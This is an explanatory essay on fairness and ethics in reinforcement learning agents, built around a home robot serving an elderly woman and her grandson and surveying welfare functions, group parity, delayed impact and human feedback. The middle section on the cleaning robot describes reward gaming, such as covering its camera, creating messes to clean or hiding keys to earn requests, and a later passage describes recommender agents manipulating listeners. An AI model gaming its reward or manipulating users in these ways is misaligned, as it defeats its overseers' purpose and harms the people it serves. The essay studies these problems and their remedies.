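# Ethics and fairness of reinforcement learning agents in everyday life: the problems, the technical remedies and the rules

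## What reinforcement learning agents do in everyday life and why their conduct raises ethical questions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody shows the agent the right action, whereas in supervised learning, the more common method, a program studies examples that people have labelled with the answer. Researchers have developed the idea since the late 1970s with tools from control theory and some inspiration from animal psychology. They did much of their testing in games and simulations, where a bad move loses points. Ethical questions arise when the agent's surroundings include people, such as a patient or someone asleep in the next room, because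 a bad move can harm them.

### One robot, two residents

For example, a wheeled robot with a camera, a microphone and an arm might work in a flat that Ada shares with her grandson Ben. Ada is 82, speaks softly and walks with a frame, while Ben is 25, speaks loudly and leaves for work on weekdays. The robot fetches things, carries laundry and cleans the floors for both of them.

At every step the robot receives an observation, which consists of the current camera image, the latest second of sound and the angles of its joints. It then performs an action, such as driving to the kitchen or closing its gripper. It chooses each action from what it observes using a rule called its policy, and learning means changing that rule. In this example, the maker has set the reward at 1 for every request the robot completes and 0 the rest of the time.

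An agent's observation space is the set of all inputs it could receive, and its size varies enormously. A heating controller may read a handful of sensors, while the two-armed robot in *BEE* (2026), a study of learning on a physical machine, has three colour cameras of 480 by 640 pixels, which together produce about 2.8 million numbers at a time. With inputs like these, the right action is hardly ever a weighted sum of the readings. In such a nonlinear decision space, a small change in the picture can mean that the gripper is facing a hand instead of a cup, and the robot should act quite differently.

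An agent that pursued only its next reward would be short-sighted, so what it maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ at 0.9, the third reward from now counts for 0.81 of what it would count for if it came at once. The value of an action, which textbooks write as Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on. Many agents estimate these values from experience. After each step they apply a correction:

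Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward r received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can affect Ada. A request from Ben takes the robot one step. A request from Ada takes three, because the robot has to ask her to repeat herself and then steer round her frame. On Sunday, Ben always has another errand ready. Serving him without pause brings a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Serving Ada once and then going back to Ben brings 0.81 for her request and 7.29 for everything after it, a total of 8.1. Turning to Ada has the lower value at every step of the day, so the best policy under this reward never serves her,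 even though nobody programmed the robot to prefer the young.

The agent can only estimate the value of actions it has tried, so it must sometimes take one that does not look best, which is called exploration. The simplest method is to pick an action at random a small fraction of the time.

### Where such agents work

Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe reinforcement learning as central to many autonomous systems in robotics, driving and healthcare. In healthcare, some agents help decide which patient gets which care. The robot in *BEE* practises putting a phone on charge and aligning cloth while an operator stands by to intervene. Some of the clearest cases are in home climate control. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let an agent adjust the thermostat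 of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. By their count, all earlier peer-reviewed field tests in homes totalled 43 days. The trial in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) ran in a real home from 24 March to 5 April 2026.

Many robot vacuums do not belong on this list, because they follow navigation that engineers programmed and no reward changes what they do. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, class vacuums and mowers as "limited systems" and note that most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines. Humanoid shipments are projected to rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026, and a San Francisco company is counting on humanoids for a house-cleaning service, as Frandino (2026) reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*. But you can tell little from a robot's human shape about how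 it acquired its behaviour. The humanoid that Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) built in *HomeBody* tidied a kitchen it had never been in, directed by a general-purpose model that takes in images and text, without any further policy learning. How a machine acquired its behaviour matters because several of the worries below apply only to machines that learn by reward, and some only to those that go on learning after they arrive.

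### How an agent differs from a classifier

Most research on fairness in machine learning developed around classifiers, programs that decide cases one at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. A classifier treats each case as separate, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's decisions affect the situations it faces next. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives the example of a power plant that serves several neighbourhoods and can change the price of electricity or cut neighbourhoods off when demand exceeds capacity. Each choice alters the price, the demand and which neighbourhoods are without power at the next step, so examining a single decision shows little about who will end up without electricity.

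The same can happen in the flat. Suppose the robot takes strict turns between Ada and Ben, but each evening it leaves Ben's parcels in the corridor because that is the quickest place to drop them. The next morning, the pile slows down every errand for Ada, so she gets worse service despite having equal turns. Drawing on earlier work, *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) warns that applying a fairness constraint to single decisions without accounting for the feedback that follows can harm some of the groups concerned.

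An agent that learns by trial also has to try its actions on people. In the Indiana house, the temperature fell on the agent's second day, the occupants reported discomfort, and the agent quickly recalibrated towards comfort. They reported discomfort twice more in February, though the house was then at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for. This was a mild case, because Mulayim and colleagues had built in no deliberate exploration. The house got cold at the start because the agent initially gave almost no weight to temperature. Deliberate exploration would add trials made only to gather information, and there is no reason to expect these to affect everyone equally. Because Ada is at home all week, she would experience most of the robot's clumsy first attempts, while Ben would come home to the improved policy.

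Exploration can also help the weaker party. Gajane and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. An ordinary supervised program tended to pick people from groups with a proven record and selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. With a program that also explored, their share of the applicants selected more than doubled, and the quality of the selections, measured by eventual hiring rates, rose as well. The test used past records, so it did not affect who was actually interviewed. Still, it gives reason to think that an agent that never explores will keep neglecting groups that are poorly represented in past records.

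Something that is not in the reward, and does not affect anything that is, has no influence on the agent's choices. The designers must also decide how much each thing in the reward counts relative to the others. Mulayim and colleagues had to put a price on being cold. After some simulations, they set it by hand at 3 dollars for each degree away from the target for an hour, against 15 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity and a further charge for peak demand. On one cold day, the agent kept the house one to two degrees below what the occupants preferred and used 79.4 kilowatt-hours, compared with 92.9 under ordinary thermostat control in similar weather.

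Over the month the agent saved an estimated 20.9% of heating energy, with a wide margin of error (2.6 to 38.3%). The house was also colder, averaging 18.3 °C against 19.9 °C under ordinary control. When the researchers corrected for this difference, the saving shrank to 8.0%, which suggests that more than half of the original saving came from the lower temperature. On a standard index of thermal discomfort, the share of people likely to be dissatisfied rose from 7% to about 14%, above the 10% that practitioners usually accept.

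The formula's single target temperature for the whole house matters more for fairness, because it cannot account for one occupant feeling the cold more than another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, occupants could set a separate comfort range for each zone. This accommodates different preferences between rooms, but not between people in the same room.

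Agents also differ from classifiers in their data. Engineers can check a classifier against a fixed set of cases, but an agent that keeps learning while in use learns from a record that its own past conduct helped to make. If the microphone often misses Ada's voice and the robot does nothing, she will stop asking after a while. The record then contains few requests from her, so the robot lowers its estimate of the value of waiting near her and parks outside Ben's door. Anyone who reads the log will still find that the robot serves nearly every request it registers. Reuel and Ma describe a similar loop on a video platform, where an agent that gives minority creators less exposure may drive them away, leaving more uniform content and less satisfied viewers.

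A less dramatic version of this problem appeared in the heating test. The agent did not vary its settings to learn from the results, and its estimate of how much the sun warms the house drifted below zero, as if sunlight cooled the rooms. Mulayim and colleagues name a shortage of informative data as one possible cause.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made the cleaning robot a stock example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked how a fictional office-cleaning robot could do harm that its designer never intended, which they called an accident.

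Some accidents are side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path if that is faster. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that the robot should leave intact. Penalising any change to the room would be more general, but the robot would then resist changes that other people make. In the flat, it would push Ada's chair back each time she moved it. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still, and penalises only the changes the robot caused. Yet standing still can also do harm, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy.

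Other accidents happen when an agent games the reward, earning it in a way that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can close its eyes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a household version in which the robot knocks a towel over itself. If the reward goes up with each mess cleaned, the robot can make messes to clean. If designers reward bleach use because it normally rises with cleanliness, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Capping the total reward does not solve the problem, because a robot with its eyes shut still collects the full amount. Ada and Ben's robot, which earns a point for each completed request, could earn more by putting Ben's keys on a high shelf and waiting for him to ask for them.

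Exploration can also cause accidents. A robot that experiments with ways of mopping should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Designers can forbid that move in advance, and Amodei and colleagues grant that such prohibitions work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A home with pets, medicines and visitors does not fit that condition well. In another of their examples, an office robot meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap.

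These cleaning-robot examples are thought experiments. They were credible in 2016 because agents in video games had already found and exploited glitches to win. Whether a home robot would do the same depends on how it learns and how much it can do. The worry about omissions applies even to agents that don't find such exploits, as the thermostat in Indiana shows.

### Unfairness and other wrongs

Amodei and colleagues treated accidents as a separate class of problem from fairness and privacy, which they also thought deserved work. The separation is useful because unfairness, unlike injury, can only be detected by comparing people or groups. It occurs when one fares worse than another without a good reason. A robot that scalds Ada and Ben equally often is dangerous, even though it treats them alike. If it serves both of them safely but always serves Ada last for no good reason, it is unfair,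 even though it injures nobody.

Nashed and colleagues find the same split in the research. Algorithmic fairness researchers mostly study whether some people are more exposed than others to a system's failures. Researchers in ethical decision making, which comes from the study of agents and planning, examine whether a system follows rules that should minimise harm. The two communities have largely developed separately. Even within fairness, researchers must choose between treating similar individuals similarly and treating groups, such as age bands, similarly.

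Intrusion on privacy is a separate problem from unequal treatment. A camera that records Ada in the bathroom wrongs her even if it also records Ben there. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), which presents a method for agents to learn from people's unprompted reactions, lists discrimination and breach of privacy as distinct risks. Checking for discrimination can also intrude on privacy, because the maker needs a log of who asked for what and when to find out whether Ada waits longer than Ben.

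Loss of choice occurs when the agent makes a decision that belongs to the person, such as clearing Ada's table every evening because a clear table earns a high reward. She may be no worse off than Ben and in no danger, but whether to clear the table is still her decision.

Manipulation goes further and changes what the person wants. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical music service whose agent earns reward for the number of listens. Fans of Band C listen most and fans of Band A much less, so an agent that explores for long enough can learn to turn listeners away from A and towards C. The bands could complain of unfairness, but the listeners would have reason to object to being manipulated even if the agent had manipulated them all equally. A review cited in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*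 (2021) likewise lists unfair recommendations, encroachment on autonomy, loss of privacy and manipulation as separate concerns.

A remedy for one of these wrongs may therefore leave the others as they were. All of them follow from choices people made. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, sort those choices by how far ahead the agent looks, what its reward measures, what information it receives and how many agents learn together. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed four broad responses, which makers and regulators can combine. Designers can write fairness into the objective, so that the agent's score rises when the person it serves worst does better. Where nobody manages to write a good reward by hand, they can let the agent learn acceptable conduct from people's demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. They can set explicit rules that forbid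 certain actions, however much reward those actions would bring. And the law can hold the people who build and run the agent responsible for what it does.

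## Writing fairness into the agent's objective

Ada's robot passed her over on Sunday because its reward included no penalty for doing so. If the maker told its engineers to keep older residents in mind, the robot would act differently only if they changed a number that the learning procedure uses. This is the main reason to write fairness into the objective. Designers can change the score so that neglecting Ada loses points, or they can add a constraint, which is a condition that the policy must meet however well it scores.

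An objective can also account for effects that a check on single decisions misses. An agent scored on Ada's return can learn to keep Ben's parcels out of the corridor, which it would never learn from a tally of turns. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers usually add up the benefits to all users, and that the largest total may come from sacrificing some users. A designer who leaves fairness out of the objective has still decided how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. Writing that decision down as a formula at least lets other people dispute it.

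### A rule about actions

The first precise rule came from Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a title that Reuel and Ma's later survey shares. In any situation, the agent may choose one action with higher probability than another only if its true long-term value is higher. In symbols:

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s)

Here Q* is that true value, and P is the probability that the agent picks the action. Two equally good actions must therefore have equal probability. The rule uses long-term value because a rule about immediate reward would forbid every short-term sacrifice. It must also hold, with high probability, at every step of learning. Jabbari and colleagues insisted on this because applicants rejected by a hiring program lose the job even if the program is still learning.

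They showed how much the rule slows learning with an example that works like a corridor of n rooms. In each room the agent can go right, to the next room, or left, which sends it back to the start. Every room gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the agent has seen the last room, it cannot know whether right is better than left, so the rule makes it choose between them with equal probability every time. It reaches the end only after an unbroken run of rights, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, or roughly a million for 20 rooms. With k actions in each room, the number of steps grows like kⁿ. Ordinary agents learn much faster, in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, because they can favour whatever they have not yet tried.

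Jabbari and colleagues then loosened the rule in two ways. Approximate-choice fairness lets the probability of picking a worse action exceed that of picking a better one by at most α. This helps little, because the bound still grows exponentially with the number of rooms, although with two actions and an α of 0.1, the bound for 20 rooms drops from about a million to about 27,000.

Approximate-action fairness applies the margin to the actions' values instead, so the agent must respect the order of two actions only when their values differ by more than α. Learning time then grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent looks, rather than with the number of states. With two actions, the exponential term is about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99.

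Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-E³, meets this looser standard. In an unfamiliar situation it acts at random until it has enough data to estimate the value of every action. It then rules out actions whose estimated value is more than the margin below the best, and uses the rest either to collect reward or to reach situations it does not yet know. The guaranteed learning time grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so the algorithm is mainly useful as a proof that such learning is possible, and less useful as a practical method for training a robot.

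A more basic limitation is that the rule protects actions, not people. On Sunday, serving Ben had a value of 10 and turning to Ada had a value of 8.1, so a robot that never served Ada would comply with the rule, while one that favoured her would break it. These values come from the reward, so the rule can't account for anything the reward leaves out.

The rule comes closer to protecting people in hiring, where each action chooses a person. Even there, Jabbari and colleagues concede that it permits "conditional discrimination": a firm may always pick from group A when A's applicants are better, but toss a coin when B's are better. Gajane and colleagues collect further criticisms from later work. A group that is only slightly ahead may be chosen every time, the rule doesn't correct past injustice in the data, and it assumes that somebody can measure true quality. One later proposal is to choose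 each option as often as it is likely to turn out best, so that a small lead brings only a small advantage. The original rule does protect people from being passed over out of ignorance, because the agent has to find out about everyone before it favours anyone.

### Scoring the returns of several people

To protect people, the designer can keep a separate return for each of them and combine the returns with a welfare function, a formula that turns them into one score. Siddique and colleagues require three properties of this formula. Efficiency means that a policy must score higher than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Impartiality means that the score depends only on the returns and not on whose they are, so swapping Ada's return with Ben's leaves it unchanged. The transfer principle, which economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle, means that moving some return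 from a better-off person to a worse-off one must raise the score, as long as the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them.

The generalized Gini welfare function has all three properties. Economists devised it to measure inequality of income, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, and it is still a standard choice in work on fair agents. The designer sorts the returns from lowest to highest, multiplies them by weights that shrink along the list, and adds up the results:

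W = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_D v_D, with v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_D and w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D

Here v₁ is the return of whoever is worst off, D is the number of people, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose policy A gives two residents returns of 10 and 2, and policy B gives them 5 each. The plain sum ranks A first, by 12 to 10. With a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off resident and 1/3 on the other, A scores 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.67 and B scores 5, so B ranks first.

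Changing the weights gives other well-known standards. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the max-min rule, which researchers trace to the philosopher John Rawls and which is also used in training from human feedback. Under pure max-min, returns of 5 and 5 score the same as returns of 5 and 9, although the second pair is better for one person and worse for nobody. The Gini formula scores the second pair higher.

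A fairness formula can have all three properties and still leave Ada ignored if the worse-off person's weight is too low. In the Sunday example, Ada's requests take three steps, so Ben loses about 3.3 units of return for every unit she gains. With weights of 2/3 for the worse-off person and 1/3 for the other, serving only Ben scores 3.33, while giving each of them a return of 2.3 scores 2.3, so the robot would go on ignoring Ada. Equal returns score higher only if the worse-off person's weight exceeds about 0.77. At weights of 4/5 and 1/5, they score 2.3, against 2 for serving only Ben. The transfer principle does not determine which policy is better here, because it covers only transfers that leave the total unchanged, and equalizing the returns lowers the total from 10 to 4.6.

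Siddique and colleagues trained policies on the Gini formula by adapting three standard methods. Two of these, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), repeatedly adjust a neural network's parameters in small steps to raise the return. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update. In the fair versions, a second network, the critic, estimates the return each user can expect. The procedure sorts these estimates, gives the largest weight to the user who is currently worst off and changes the policy to raise the weighted sum. If Ada overtakes Ben, their weights swap at the next update. The third method, the deep Q-network (DQN), learns the value of each action. Its fair version learns a separate value of each action for each user and picks the action with the best Gini score.

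Siddique and colleagues tested the methods in three simulations, in which the agent protected endangered sea otters and the abalone they eat, ran the traffic lights at a junction of four roads, or shared a network's capacity among 16 computers. They halved the weight at each place in the order, so the weights for two users would be 2/3 and 1/3. In all three simulations, the fair versions had higher Gini scores and more even outcomes than the standard ones. The scarcer species did better than under standard training, though the two populations together were smaller. The average wait at the junction went up, but Siddique and colleagues describe the increase as limited.

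These results show that the training works, at least in simulation. They show less about fairness between people, because the users were species, roads and machines. The formula treats all users as interchangeable, an assumption Siddique and colleagues state openly. That is reasonable for roads, but Ada may depend on the robot in a way that Ben does not. Because the formula uses only returns, it accounts for this difference only if the designer has already built it into how the returns are measured.

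With a Gini formula, the returns must also be on a common scale, because changing the units of one person's return can reverse the ranking of policies. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) makes a case for Nash welfare, which multiplies the returns instead of adding them. A change in one person's units then changes every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

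### Fair on average or fair each time

Suppose a third policy tosses a coin. Heads gives Ada 10 and Ben nothing, and tails does the reverse. Each has an expected return of 5, so a formula applied to expected returns gives the coin toss the same score as policy B, even though every toss leaves one of them with nothing. If the designer scores each outcome and then averages the scores, the two policies no longer get the same score.

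| Formula | Policy A (10 and 2) | Policy B (5 and 5) | Coin toss, expected returns scored | Coin toss, each outcome scored, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gini (2/3, 1/3) | 4.67 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Nash (product) | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about which way is right. Siddique and colleagues apply the formula to expected returns and note that a randomized policy can then be fairer than any deterministic one. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports this approach, arguing that scoring outcomes one by one cannot guarantee fair treatment. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) instead score each outcome and then average the scores. They proved that, for Nash welfare, finding even a roughly optimal policy this way is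 computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to write out as a table. They still built a version of Q-learning for this objective that provably converges and did better in their experiments than methods based on weighted sums.

The right answer probably depends on what the agent is handing out. If a hospital has one free bed and two patients with equal claims, a lottery may be the fairest option available. For a service that goes on for years, it matters how often the lottery is held. A robot that tosses a coin every morning will give Ada and Ben roughly half the days each within a few months, but if it tosses only once, on the day it is installed, one of them will never get help. Expected returns can be identical in both cases, so a designer who uses them should also specify the period over which the shares have to even out.

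A second difficulty is that the fairest plan can change as the agent goes along. Siddique and colleagues give an example with three situations in which the fairest plan from the start calls for one action in the second situation, but an agent that starts its calculation there would choose the other. The new calculation leaves out what each person has already received. In the flat, whom to serve at noon may depend on who got help in the morning. The usual step-by-step updates assume that the best plan stays best, so they can't be applied directly. The difficulty disappears when the agent maximises the long-run average reward instead of a discounted return. Siddique and colleagues also proved that a discount factor close to 1 gives nearly the same result, and in the traffic-light simulation 0.99 did about as well as 0.99999.

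### Equal outcomes for groups

Law and public debate are often about groups. A group constraint refers to them explicitly, unlike a welfare function over individuals. Demographic parity, as adapted for agents, requires the average return to be the same for two groups, such as patients who can walk unaided and patients who cannot. Conditional parity requires this only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as medical priority. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who ought to get the benefit, the same share receive it in each group. Counterfactual fairness compares how the agent treats a person with how it would treat the same person if their sensitive attribute were different.

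The designer must also decide whether to equalise treatment or outcomes. Gajane and colleagues describe work on vaccine allocation that aimed to equalise outcomes, because an even distribution might not be fair when age or position in a network of contacts puts some people at greater risk.

Fairness is harder to measure for an agent than for a classifier. In *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues observe that an agent may encounter only some of the groups at a time. For example, a program that checks card payments may receive them from different continents at different hours. The agent can therefore compare groups only over a history of decisions, and somebody has to choose how long that history is. In their fraud simulation, a history of 200 decisions led to different policies from a history of 500.

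Equal opportunity also requires the agent to learn afterwards which decisions were right. An employer finds out how good its hires are, but not how good the rejected applicants would have been. Similarly, the log of Ada's robot is missing the requests the robot failed to hear.

The designer can enforce parity as a strict constraint or subtract a penalty that grows with the gap. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, took the second course. They subtract from PPO's usual objective a multiple of

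α · |G₁ − G₀| + β · |V₁ − V₀|

G₁ and G₀ are the average returns that the two groups received in the last run, and V₁ and V₀ are the average future returns that the critic predicts for them. The first term penalises a gap that has already appeared, and the second penalises a gap that the critic predicts. The designer sets the weights α and β.

One of the two tests was a simulated hospital with 300 arrivals a day. Three learning agents sent patients to wards, assigned escorts and moved doctors around. Patients with impaired mobility needed an escort and so risked delay. With ordinary PPO, the hospital treated about 106 patients a day, and the average rewards of the two groups differed by 6.83. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the fair version narrowed the gap to 5.31, but the hospital treated only 69 patients a day. A milder setting kept the number at 106 and narrowed the gap to 6.62, while another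 setting left the gap slightly wider than under ordinary PPO. With a rival method called SOTO, which trains part of its policy on a welfare function, the hospital treated 240 patients a day with a gap of 9.10.

The smallest gap does not seem to be the best result here, because SOTO treated about three and a half times as many patients as the version with the narrowest gap, and some of the extra patients presumably had impaired mobility. All the methods also sent about half of the patients or more to the wrong ward. La Malfa and colleagues say that their findings should prompt discussion and not serve directly as a basis for policy.

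An earlier version of the paper (2025) shows more clearly how much each group loses. It used a game in which agents grow and eat berries, and half of them can move only every other turn. The policy that came closest to parity between slow and fast agents cut the rewards of the fast ones by 56% and of the slow ones by 53%, compared with ordinary PPO. La Malfa and colleagues present this as a sacrifice that both groups share. But it is a strange remedy for the slow agents, who lost over half their rewards so that the fast ones would not have more than they did, an outcome philosophers call levelling down.

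Penalizing the gap between people's returns can lead an agent to make everyone worse off. Suppose one policy gives Ben 10 and Ada 6, and another gives them 3 each. If the designer adds up the returns and subtracts three times the gap, the unequal policy scores 16 − 12 = 4 and the equal one scores 6, so the robot learns the equal policy even though it halves Ada's return. Under the Gini formula, the unequal policy scores higher whatever the weights, because efficiency requires a policy that is better for everyone to score higher. This is a good reason to prefer a welfare function when the aim is to help the worse-off group. A gap penalty makes more sense where inequality is itself the wrong, as it may be when the law forbids a difference in treatment, but the designer should then report what each group receives as well as the difference.

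Adding a fairness requirement normally reduces performance somewhat. Reuel and Ma explain that the requirement adds a restriction or another goal, so the best policy that meets it cannot score higher on the original measure than the best policy without it. But systems in use are seldom the best possible, and Gajane and colleagues report cases where fairness and performance improved together. One method for sharing a wireless network treated the connections more evenly and raised overall performance by 10 to 20%. Another, for smart homes and driver assistance, made the system 1.5 times as fair and improved people's experience by 40 to 60%, compared with systems that did not adapt to the individual. The original measure may also leave out some of the benefits of fairness, since people who feel unfairly treated tend to trust a system less and work less well with it.

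### When definitions conflict

Critics object that fairness has no single definition to write into the objective. Reuel and Ma found the definitions in this field highly inconsistent and some mutually exclusive. Researchers studying a particular application, such as wireless networks, tend to adopt a definition that suits it, often with little justification. Reuel and Ma know of no structured way to choose a definition and doubt that a general one will ever win agreement.

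The conflict appears even with two people and one robot. Suppose each of Ada's requests takes the robot three steps and each of Ben's takes one. If the robot completes equal numbers of requests for them, it spends three quarters of its working time on Ada's. If it gives them equal time, it completes three of Ben's requests for every one of Ada's. Both arrangements are defensible, but no policy that completes any requests can achieve both.

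Cimpean and colleagues measured such conflicts in simulation. In one scenario, an agent built a team of 20 or 100 employees from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. It came close to treating men and women equally but was less successful at treating similar individuals similarly. When foreign women were a small minority among the applicants for the team of 20, individual fairness fell a little further, because the agent was balancing the sexes without regard to nationality. In the fraud scenario, the agent was trained on group measures that compared customers from two continents. It improved those measures, but fairness between individual customers stayed low.

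They respond to the conflict by treating each kind of fairness as a separate objective alongside the main reward, rather than looking for one formula. They train a network to produce a range of policies, none of which another policy beats on every objective. People can then see the trade-offs of each policy before they choose. This suits the flat, where Ada and Ben might find it easier to choose between two weekly schedules than between two definitions of fairness. Reuel and Ma mention a related idea, that users could state their own expectations of fairness so that the system would not depend only on the designer's interpretation.

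This reply makes the choice visible but doesn't justify any particular choice, and somebody still has to decide whose preference counts when Ada and Ben pick different schedules. The objection is therefore right that a designer can't call an agent fair without saying in what sense. It is a much weaker argument for leaving fairness out, because an agent trained on the plain total still divides its help between Ada and Ben in some proportion, and nobody has justified that proportion either.

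### When a fair rule does harm later

Another objection is that a rule can be fair at each step and still leave the group it protects worse off. The standard source, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2018), studies how a lender's decisions change borrowers' credit scores, which rise when they repay and fall when they default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repaying adds 10 points and defaulting takes away 20. Applicants with a 60% chance of repaying would then lose 2 points on average if they got a loan. A cautious lender would refuse them, leaving their scores unchanged. If a parity rule makes the lender approve more people from a group with lower scores, it will approve these applicants next, and the group's average score will fall.

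Liu and colleagues followed the effects of common fairness criteria for one step and found that the criteria do not, in general, lead to improvement over time. Many people had previously assumed that such criteria help the groups they are meant to protect.

*Fairness is not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) extends the lending example to many steps, using a simulation tool described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020). Equal opportunity here means approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. The paper shows that a lender can achieve this every year and still miss it over the whole period.

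The same arithmetic could affect Ada's robot. Suppose it completes half of everyone's requests on weekdays, when it is busy, and 90% at weekends. Ada makes 50 requests on weekdays and 10 at the weekend, while Ben, who is out at work during the week, makes 10 and 50. Their completion rates are equal each day, but over the whole week the robot completes 34 of Ada's 60 requests and 50 of Ben's 60.

People can also respond to unfairness by leaving, as Ada does when she stops asking. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated lending to applicants who may opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fared. An audit of only the remaining applicants would miss the people with the strongest complaint.

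However, a rule applied at one step does not always do harm later. Liu and colleagues cite a model of the labour market by Hu and Chen, in which imposing demographic parity on temporary jobs provably leads to an equitable outcome in permanent ones. Gajane and colleagues cite a review of affirmative action in hiring that found clear benefits for minority and low-income communities and little evidence of weaker performance. Whether a rule helps or harms in the long run depends on how people's circumstances change in response to it, which cannot be determined from the rule alone.

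Supporters of fair objectives can answer that these cases are arguments against judging fairness one step at a time, and that reinforcement learning was designed to avoid judging actions that way. If the objective includes each group's long-term return, and that return reflects changes in credit scores, then a policy is rated lower for granting a loan that is likely to end in default.

Designers can also constrain the later effect directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping its delayed impact on people within limits the user sets. The paper acknowledges that some applications will need fairness both now and later. Reuel and Ma would similarly like agents to be fair throughout a run, whereas most existing methods aim for fairness by the end of it.

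These methods all depend on knowing how decisions affect people later. The method for classifiers needs a measure of delayed impact for each person in its data, and an agent that learns in simulation needs a model of how people respond. Lenders can at least follow credit scores from year to year. Ada might come to walk less because the robot fetches everything, but a count of completed requests would not show that.

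## Learning acceptable conduct from people

A count of completed requests also leaves out whether the robot blocked Ada's way, woke her from a nap or left a knife where a visiting child could reach it. The right action depends on circumstances. The robot should let Ada sleep, for example, unless she has left the gas on. Nobody can list every such case in advance, just as nobody can list everything the robot must not break. But Ada can watch two recordings of the robot carrying soup past her chair and easily say which she prefers.

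That is the main argument for letting an agent learn its conduct from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists as an advantage of the method that people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate it or write a reward that produces it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adds that in many real problems, writing a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. Learning from people also gives the residents a say. Ada can object to something no engineer thought of without knowing what a welfare function is.

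### Kinds of feedback

One of the examples that Metz and colleagues use is a household robot. However well its maker has trained it, it still has to learn where its new owners keep things and which behaviour they dislike. They can teach it in four main ways:

- **Ratings:** Ada gives a delivery four marks out of five.
- **Comparisons:** Ada watches two deliveries and picks the better one.
- **Demonstrations:** Ben guides the robot's arm through loading the dishwasher.
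- **Corrections:** Ada pushes the arm away when it comes too close to her face.

A rating conveys how good something was, but one person's four may be another's three. Comparisons avoid that problem and take little effort, but they provide little information. Demonstrations provide much more, but they require someone who can do the task, so Ada could not show the robot how to lift a full laundry basket. People can correct a mistake as it happens, but only if they notice it. They also give feedback unintentionally, such as by frowning, and the EMPATHIC method uses this kind of feedback.

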